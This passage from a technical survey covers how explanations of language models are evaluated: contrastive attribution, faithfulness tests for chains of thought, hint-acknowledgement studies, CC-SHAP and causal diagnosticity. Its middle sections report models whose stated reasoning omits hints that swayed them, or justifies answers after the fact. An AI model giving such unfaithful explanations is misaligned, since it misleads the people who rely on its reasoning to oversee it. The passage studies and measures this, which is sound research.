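$$\frac{1.2 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.0}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.9^2}\,\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1.0^2}} \approx 0.75.$$

The explanations differ but have a lot in common, presumably because both nouns make a verb likely. Someone who saw only the explanation of "are" might think "cabinet" was almost as good a reason for the plural as "keys". The difference between the explanations isolates grammatical number, with "keys" strongly favouring "are" and "cabinet" slightly favouring "is".

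Subtracting makes sense because of how a language model turns raw scores into probabilities. If $\ell$ is a word's raw score and $p$ its probability, then

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{are}}}{p_{\text{is}}} = \ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every word's score therefore doesn't change any probability. If "cabinet" added another 0.5 to the score of every word in the vocabulary, the cosine similarity would rise to 0.84, but the model's predictions would stay the same. The differences would still be 1.0 and −0.1.

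### Four measures

Few papers propose measures of contrastivity. Dembinsky and colleagues found five publications for metrics that compare explanations of different outcomes, two for metrics that compare explanations of different inputs, and two for the check with shuffled labels. They found 75 publications for the largest group of perturbation metrics.

**Similarity between two targets.** The evaluator explains two outcomes for the same input and measures how far apart the explanations are, for instance by the distance between their lists of scores. Nauta and colleagues found this measure only in papers about heatmaps. A model's attention weights clearly fail this test because they are the same whichever outcome the evaluator explains, so they cannot distinguish "are" from "is".

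Nauta and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which explains the least likely class and counts how often the explanation is not empty. This suits images that don't contain the class. It is too strict for signed scores on text, where a word may be unlikely because other words count against it.

**Recovering the target.** A second model predicts the outcome from the explanation alone. This is easy in the "keys" example because the score for "keys" is 1.2 in one explanation and 0.2 in the other. The same pair can therefore have quite high cosine similarity and still be perfectly distinguishable to a classifier. But as Hsia and colleagues showed with EVAL-X, the second model may predict the outcome correctly even if the explanation is incorrect. Nauta and colleagues report that the papers they reviewed compare the second model's prediction with the true label. A correct explanation of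 a wrong prediction would then count as a failure.

**Distinct explanations for distinct inputs.** DFKI describes this measure as the share of inputs, or of pairs of inputs, that get different explanations. Explanations made of random numbers would score 100%. A correct method could score badly when many outcomes have the same reason, for example when a lender's model rejects every applicant below a certain income. The measure is useful mainly for catching a method that gives nearly every input the same explanation.

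**Shuffled training labels.** Adebayo and colleagues trained one model on the true labels and another on randomly permuted labels. They trained the second model until it got more than 95% of its training examples right, which it could only do by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then generated explanations of both models' predictions for the same test images. If a method gives similar explanations for both models, it is probably insensitive to the relationship between inputs and labels.

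*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that most methods produced very similar-looking maps of a handwritten zero for the two models. Some of the similarity metrics still detected a difference that was hard to see. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three such metrics: rank correlation, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of gradients. Whether two maps count as different can depend on which metric the evaluator chooses.

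This check compares two models, whereas the other requirements compare two outcomes or two inputs for one model. Attention weights could easily pass it because retraining changes them, yet still be identical for every outcome.

### Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations

Ordinary explanations of language models often attribute a prediction to the word just before it. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The word "from" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog", and when they replaced "crying" with "walking", it highlighted "stop".

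They adapted three attribution methods. Let $S_t$ be the model's score for the predicted word and $S_f$ its score for the rival. Contrastive erasure zeroes a word's embedding and measures how much this hurts the prediction compared with the rival:

$$\big[S_t(x) - S_t(x \setminus x_i)\big] - \big[S_f(x) - S_f(x \setminus x_i)\big]$$

Contrastive gradient times input uses the gradient of $S_t - S_f$ in place of the gradient of $S_t$. In both cases the result is one ordinary explanation minus the other. This doesn't work for the third method, the length of the gradient, because subtracting lengths can lose the contrast. If a word's gradient is (3, 0) for the prediction and (0, 3) for the rival, both have a length of 3 (adding absolute values, as Yin and Neubig do), so subtracting the lengths gives 0. The gradients have to be subtracted first, which gives (3, −3), with a length of 6.

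#### Finding the grammatical evidence

The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Yin and Neubig wrote rules to mark the word that decides which version is grammatical, in this case "Katherine", and checked how high each explanation ranked that word. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the marked word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table averages their results over 11 grammatical patterns.

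| Method | GPT-2: ordinary | GPT-2: contrastive | GPT-Neo: ordinary | GPT-Neo: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

The contrastive versions are better in every case, but most of the gains are small. Ordinary explanations barely beat the random baseline, which is high because the sentences are short.

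The effect of contrast varies widely between patterns, which the averages don't show. For "herself" and "himself", contrast raised the score of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For "Phillip was lifting this mouse" and "this mice", it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51. In the second pattern, the decisive word, "this", comes immediately before the prediction, where the ordinary method tends to assign high importance anyway, so its score of 0.98 is weak evidence that it detected agreement in number. Yin and Neubig report that contrast generally helps more when the evidence is further from the prediction.

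That doesn't explain all the losses. On the "mouse" pattern, contrastive erasure on GPT-2 scored 0.35, below the random score of 0.44. Comparing "mouse" with "mice" should cancel nearly everything except number and rank "this" highest. GPT-2 may rely on other words, or the zeroed embedding may disturb it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because its answer key is based on what English grammar requires, not on what the model uses, so strictly it measures plausibility.

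#### Helping people predict the model

In the second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had assigned a higher probability. The model was wrong in half the cases, so the students could not reliably predict its choice just by knowing the correct word.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses (%) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) | Judged useful (%) |
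|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations help people simulate the model. The estimated advantage over ordinary explanations is 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold. With 4,000 answers spread over five conditions, that advantage is 12 or 13 more correct guesses per method. When the model was wrong, even the best explanations left people close to the 50% accuracy expected by chance. The clearest effect was on people's opinions, as they found contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure.

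### Later work on tokens and events

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same subtraction to a method that traces through the network how much each input token adds to a word's logit. It tests this on the same kind of grammatical pairs. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the gradient versions inherit the usual error of approximating the model as linear. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) notes that these methods are also limited to comparing single tokens rather than whole generated texts.

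Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used contrast to diagnose mistakes on realistic benchmarks. For each failure, they located the first wrong token and looked for an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They then used a version of LRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' raw scores to the input. In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its attribution showed this effect only in the larger Qwen3-4B, not in Qwen3-0.6B.

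Only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair of tokens for such a comparison. On three of the four benchmarks, the most common obstacle was finding a suitable rival token or, for coding, the first wrong token. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a good pair. For instance, after "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$", the model gave the digit 0 a higher probability than the correct 1, probably because of a faulty calculation, which no word in the prompt can explain.

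Tan and colleagues also checked the explanations by masking the top-ranked tokens in 60 failures. Masking 1.7 tokens on average was enough to change the wrong prediction, compared with 3.7 when the tokens were ranked by plain gradients. This supports the rankings but does not fully test contrast, because any change from the wrong token counted, even if the model did not predict the named rival instead.

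The same subtraction would work for next-event prediction, but there seems to be little comparable research. The search that Yaacov and colleagues use accepts any trace with a different prediction, so it explains why the model predicted this activity rather than anything else. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) also accepts any different prediction, formally defining a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction.

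If an explanation only has to show a change that alters the prediction, it doesn't need to specify the alternative when there are just two outcomes. When there are more, it may answer the wrong question. Suppose a model predicts that "approve claim" comes next. Changing the damage assessment might turn the prediction into "reject claim", while deleting an invoice might turn it into "request documents". Both changes alter the prediction, but only the damage assessment matters to a manager who asks why the model did not predict a rejection.

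### Outcomes that share their evidence

Low similarity between two explanations is desirable only if the outcomes rest on different evidence. "Are" and "were" are both plural, so they should have almost the same explanation. Suppose "keys" and "cabinet" add 1.1 and 0.9 to the score of "were", and their contributions to the score of "are" differ from these by only 0.1 and 0. The two explanations then have a cosine similarity above 0.99, which would count as a serious failure under a similarity measure. But the small differences correctly indicate that these two nouns do little to decide the tense.

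*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the same problem in satellite images. If part of an image is evidence for both the target class and the comparison class, a correct method highlights it in both explanations, which makes the measured similarity misleadingly high. Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes known to depend on different evidence, such as two labels that are each determined by a different planted word.

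Two-class models cause the opposite difficulty. If the probability of "negative" is $p$, the probability of "positive" is $1 - p$, so when removing "awful" lowers one by 0.40, it raises the other by 0.40. Occlusion, gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values of these probabilities therefore give the two classes the same scores with reversed signs, for any model and any filler, however badly chosen. The cosine similarity between the two explanations is always −1, or 1 if the evaluator ignores the signs, so it doesn't measure the quality of either explanation. Contrasting the classes by subtracting one explanation from the other adds no information either, because it only doubles every score.

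### Choosing among thousands of rivals

Some tasks have a fixed set of alternatives to the model's answer. In a multiple-choice example from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), a family may travel by bus, by car, on foot or by train, so there are only three alternatives. A language model has tens of thousands, and the explanation can change completely depending on which one the answer is compared with. In "Amanda was respected by some", *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence* attributes the choice of "waitresses" over "waitress" to the word "some". When the alternative is "pictures", it attributes the choice to "respected".

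Leaving out the rival does not remove the problem. For a model that computes probabilities from raw scores in the standard way, the gradient of a word's log-probability is

$$\nabla \ln p_t = \sum_f p_f\, \nabla(\ell_t - \ell_f),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An ordinary gradient explanation of the log-probability is thus already an average of contrastive explanations, weighted by the probability of each rival. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.5, and "is" and "were" 0.25 each, and that the scores in the "keys" example come from gradient times input. The average is then 0.275 for "keys" and −0.025 for "cabinet". The strong evidence about number is still there, but the comparisons with "were" and with "are" itself have diluted it.

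Many alternative words have similar explanations for why the model didn't predict them, which makes it easier to choose which ones to compare with the predicted word. Yin and Neubig compared frequent words with 10,000 alternatives each and grouped the alternatives whose explanations were similar. When the predicted word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and other feminine forms. For "black", one group contained colours and another contained nationalities and regions. An evaluator could take one alternative from each group instead of explaining thousands of comparisons.

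Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of rival matters by trying three alternative rivals in each of 12 failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same, which they take as a sign that their conclusions are stable. However, all ten would stay the same if an explanation ignored the rival, so high overlap is reassuring only if the same evidence should matter for each alternative. That is plausible here because the alternatives all replace the same mistake.

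A technically convenient rival may not be the one the user has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, gave 200 people short stories followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" One group chose the rival they thought the questioner meant. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or, knowing the outcome, what could have happened instead. The hindsight judgements accounted for 67% of the variation in the chosen rivals, compared with 33% for expectations beforehand and 37% for closeness. This is a reason to doubt the obvious automatic rule of using the model's second most probable word as the rival, because that word is closer to an expectation beforehand than to a hindsight judgement.

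Besch and Gerstenberg also had four language models, none newer than 2025, pick the rival from the same three options. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice in 12 of 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 6 and 5. Guessing would average 5. If a system has to infer the rival, it should at least show which one it used, so that the user can correct it.

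## Measuring explanations that language models write in words

A language model that answers "no" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" may explain, "Because Rihanna is a singer". This explanation contains no importance scores, so an evaluator cannot rank words for removal, and the usual removal scores do not apply. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that the model may use different inputs to generate the explanation than it did to generate the answer, so a reasonable-sounding explanation can hide which inputs mattered to the answer.

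Some written explanations follow the answer. Others are chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering. A chain of thought is not strictly post-hoc, but people read it as an explanation. It is also part of the model's input when it chooses the answer, so researchers can alter it.

### Inserted words and hints

The word-insertion test comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023):

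1. Ask the model for an answer and an explanation.
2. Insert a word into the input and ask again, until some insertion changes the answer.
3. Check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If not, count it as unfaithful.

A program trained to choose the insertions exposed an unfaithful explanation for up to 46.38% of the inputs in a dataset. Adding random insertions raised the highest percentage to 59.04%.

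The test measures whether an explanation mentions one known influence, which is a narrow part of completeness. An explanation could mention the word and be wrong about everything else. A failure is also inconclusive, because the new word may have changed the answer by making the model rely more on another part of the input.

An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes the original test. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore also counts insertions that make little difference, such as "joyous" in "four joyous horses", and measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the inserted word and how much the answer's probabilities change. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplifies this to the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the answer,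 and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 words and 10 of the other 80. The explanations score 75% on the original test, and the correlation is 0.58. A model that mentioned a random 90% of the inserted words would score about 90% on the original test, but its expected correlation would be zero.

To evaluate chains of thought, researchers usually insert a hint into the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

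Young found in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) that these figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The paper applies three methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searches for set phrases. The second adds a panel of three language models to check chains where the search finds nothing. The third uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

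| Model | Phrase search (%) | Search plus panel (%) | Claude as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth with the panel and third with Claude. The two methods differ most on sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. The panel method accepted 97.3% of these chains and Claude accepted 53.9%. A chain that reads "the professor suggests A, but let me check" mentions the hint but does not acknowledge that it affected the answer.

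Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain which omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They drew 128 samples per question from three small models and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. With $n$ samples that follow the hint, of which $c$ mention it, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

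With the professor hint and $k = 16$, the score was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for two Llama models. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, it barely rose as $k$ grew. Zaman and Srivastava take a rise as a sign of incompleteness, arguing that more samples would not help if the model were really unfaithful.

That inference is weak. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 0.89, but a user who receives one explanation would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. However, the distinction between incomplete and incorrect chains is sound.

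### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits to the input. It measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input:

1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value $\phi_j$ for the answer, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values, $\sum_i |\phi_i|$.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
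3. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose "Rihanna", "researcher" and the remaining words contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.84.

The measure does not account for what the explanation means. "Because Rihanna is a lawyer" could draw on the same inputs as "Because Rihanna is a singer" and get the same score. The measure also weights every explanation token equally, so "is" counts as much as "singer".

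Sampling error is another concern. For an input of $p$ tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank use only $2p + 1$ subsets, or 101 for 50 tokens. They report that CC-SHAP varies little between runs, but they compared averages over 100 examples, which can be stable even when the individual scores are noisy.

### Corrupting the stated reasoning

Parcalabescu and Frank credit four tests of chains of thought to Lanham and colleagues:

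- Early answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Adding mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts as unfaithful because the reasoning apparently made no difference, but in the paraphrasing test, a changed answer counts as unfaithful because the paraphrase was supposed to keep the meaning the same.

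The first three tests measure whether the model's answer depends on the text it writes. A model that writes correct reasoning fails if it can also answer without the text, while a model that writes a text to justify a suggested answer passes if its answer depends closely on that text.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found evidence of this problem in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of more than 1,000 chains of thought that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One of its scores removes each of the $T$ reasoning steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer $a$:

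$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\big|$$

A good score would usually be higher for a faithful chain than for an unfaithful one. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this was true in only 34.9% of such pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among correct answers, chains labelled faithful scored 0.230 on average, and those labelled as after-the-fact justification scored 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can recover from a missing step, but a justification tied to a fixed answer cannot.

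GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge the chains, ranked 78.2% of pairs correctly across all four models in the benchmark. But this may be partly because language models and people find the same texts convincing. The human labels are also a doubtful measure of correctness, and Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was right.

They also tested the step-removal score without human labels, by comparing chains for problems the models had solved unaided with chains in which an unmentioned hint had changed the answer. The score was again reversed, at 38.9% for Llama and 25.1% for Qwen. They acknowledge that this result mainly supports their explanation of the reversal, because a model should depend less on its written steps for problems it can already solve.

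Another test changes the model instead of the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) train the information in one reasoning step out of the model's weights, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the model probably relied on that information. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a yes/no score, which is 1 if unlearning any step changes the answer, from the share of steps whose unlearning changes it. If unlearning changes the answer for two of a chain's five steps, the scores are 1 and 0.4. The yes/no score favours long chains because they have more steps to test. Both scores can miss a step the model relied on when another step supports the same answer.

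In the study by Zaman and Srivastava, at least 80% of chains failed the hint test. Of the failed chains from Llama-3.2-3B that they could also test by unlearning, at least half passed that test. These results are compatible because the hint test checks for an influence that the chain omits, while unlearning tests the influence of what the chain contains.

### Predicting the model's other answers

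Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested simulatability, or how far an explanation helps a reader predict the model, on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They described people or situations from seven datasets, such as patients who might have heart disease, and asked each model for a yes/no decision and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a second real case that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

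$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 30%. The models' NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it should not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

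This test measures how useful an explanation is for prediction, which is not quite the same as correctness. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG, own explanation (%) | NSG, another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
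| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations written by other models produce 88% to 95% of the same gain. Either different models decide these cases for similar reasons, or any sensible account of the answer helps the predictors. The total score is therefore poor evidence that a model is reporting on its own computation, and the small difference between its own explanations and those of other models is better evidence.

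Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less useful as hints stop swaying models' answers, whereas a relevant change to a case should always be able to change a decision. They have so far applied their own test mostly to yes/no decisions on tabular data.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests with inserted words, hints and corrupted reasoning measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, and not correctness. They say the same of CC-SHAP, though they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings. Their argument is roughly this:

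1. A correct explanation describes the process that produced the answer.
2. The tests change the text a model receives and compare what it writes.
3. Different internal processes can produce the same text.
4. Passing the tests is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is correct.

Hao's two subsequence networks illustrate the third step. They always give the same answers, but the explanation "I counted the letters" would be true of only one of them.

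Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the tests on the same 11 models. The table shows the percentages of explanations judged faithful on 100 sentence pairs. The first row covers explanations written after the answer, and the other rows cover chains of thought.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| Hint | 1 | 47 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 32 | 0 |
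| Filler tokens | 57 | 38 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 26 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 59 | 100 |

In the chain-of-thought tests, GPT-2's answers rarely change, so it scores 100% on the two tests where a changed answer can count against it and 0% on the three where an unchanged answer does. These scores are weak evidence about its explanations. Because the tests measure different things, their disagreement does not prove that every test fails to measure correctness, but it does mean that an explanation rated "faithful" on one test cannot be assumed to be "faithful" on another.

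One reply is that the strength of the objection depends on the kind of explanation. "I chose A because the professor suggested it" is partly a claim about how the answer depends on the input, and removing the suggestion tests that claim directly. The objection is much stronger against explanations that describe intermediate steps, such as "I first multiplied 2 by 3".

Another reply is to intervene inside the model, as the unlearning test does. The evaation then doesn't depend only on changes to the text, but evaluators still have to infer from a changed answer what role the erased information played.

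*From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input on different runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), it is still unclear whether current metrics measure faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower. But researchers still use self-consistency tests as faithfulness scores, as in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026).

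### Causal diagnosticity

Faithfulness metrics can be checked by applying them to explanations whose relative faithfulness is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create pairs of such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing facts in a model. They make two versions of the model that give the same answer for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one version is wrong for the other.

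| Task | Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? (No) | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to…? (France) | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is only a city in France |
| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? (2) | Grape and kiwifruit are | Countertop and kiwifruit are |
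| Multi-step reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? (Yes) | Khan had seven children | Khan had eleven children |

Each metric $F$ then scores both explanations on one version of the model. Causal diagnosticity is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the faithful explanation $u_i$ scores higher than the unfaithful one $v_i$:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F(u_i) > F(v_i)\big]$$

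This measure adapts one that Chan and colleagues introduced for attribution scores. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt and used prepared explanations that fit the edits. The multi-step task had 200 questions, and the analogy and counting tasks had 1,000 each. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, followed by Gemma-2-9B. "Simulatability" is a simpler version of the prediction test, in which a small Llama model predicts the answer to the same question with and without the explanation.

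| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| *Chain of thought* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
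| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with a random baseline of 0.5 and conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat it. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning.

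The scores near zero are less bad than they look, because the formula counts a tie as a miss and a metric that returns only pass or fail will often give both explanations the same result. Even a metric that returned pass or fail at random, with equal probability, would score only 0.25. Word insertion probably ties every time because neither prepared explanation contains the randomly inserted word. It cannot tell these pairs apart, but it does not favour the wrong explanation. Ties also exaggerate the benefit of graded scores. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler-tokens metric scored 0.824 when it measured the change in probability, compared with 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

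Scores well below 0.5 on graded metrics are more serious, because ties should be rare. On fact checking with Gemma, the filler-tokens metric apparently favoured the unfaithful explanation in about 72% of pairs, possibly because the score ignores the direction of the change in probability. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 with the faithful explanation, 0.60 with the unfaithful one and 0.85 when dots replace the explanation. The changes are 0.05 and 0.25, so the unfaithful explanation scores higher because it lowered the probability of "no".

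The best results also depend on the set-up. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Qwen experiments with MEMIT, a method that edits facts in the model's weights, and separately with explanations that the edited models wrote themselves. These are the fact-checking results:

| Metric | Facts in prompt, prepared explanations | Facts in weights, prepared explanations | Facts in prompt, model's own explanations |
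|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.504 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.475 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.478 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.478 | 0.565 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.510 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.547 |

The two highest scores fall to about chance in both variations. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But that correlation depends on simulatability and word insertion, which score near zero under both methods. For the six metrics in the table, the correlation is −0.37.

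The framework also depends on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It did so close to 100% of the time for fact checking but less than 50% of the time for analogies, so CC-SHAP's 0.939 on analogies may not be a success. Even the high figure for fact checking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faithful explanation repeats words from the fact in the prompt, which makes it more probable whether or not the edit worked.

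Scores did not consistently improve with model size. On object counting, paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.847 and 0.936 for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but on analogies it fell from 0.711 to 0.396 between the smallest and the largest. Filler tokens showed nearly the opposite pattern to paraphrasing on object counting, falling from 0.330 to 0.084. Paraphrasing gives a higher score when the answer stays the same, and filler tokens when it changes, so both results could arise if the model's answer is steadier when the explanation fits its facts. In that case, paraphrasing would pick the right explanation on object counting without testing whether the model follows the explanation's meaning.

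## Ranking explanation methods by their scores

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually report that it scores higher than older methods on one or two metrics, and conclude that it explains the model better. For that conclusion to follow, other reasonable metrics should rank the methods in the same order, the scores should be on a common scale, and the metric should not favour one kind of method for reasons unrelated to correctness. If "better" also means more useful, explanations with higher scores should help their readers more.

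### Agreement between metrics

Chan and colleagues give an example in which two removal scores rank four explanation methods in nearly opposite orders. The methods explained how a small convolutional network classified the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well".

| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip (fraction of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
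| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.8. This result comes from a single sentence, but such disagreement seems to be common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the best method on one metric was often the worst on another.

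The two metrics can conflict without either being broken, because keeping the top-ranked words and removing them are different tests. They can give opposite results, as with the review containing both "awful" and "dreadful". A paper that reports only one of the two scores can therefore reach either conclusion about the methods, depending on which one it reports, so researchers need some way to evaluate the metrics themselves.

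### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues propose to measure how often a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. They call this diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = P\big(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v\big)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores it as more faithful. For an ordinary network, nobody knows which of two explanations is more faithful. Chan and colleagues therefore compare real explanations with random ones:

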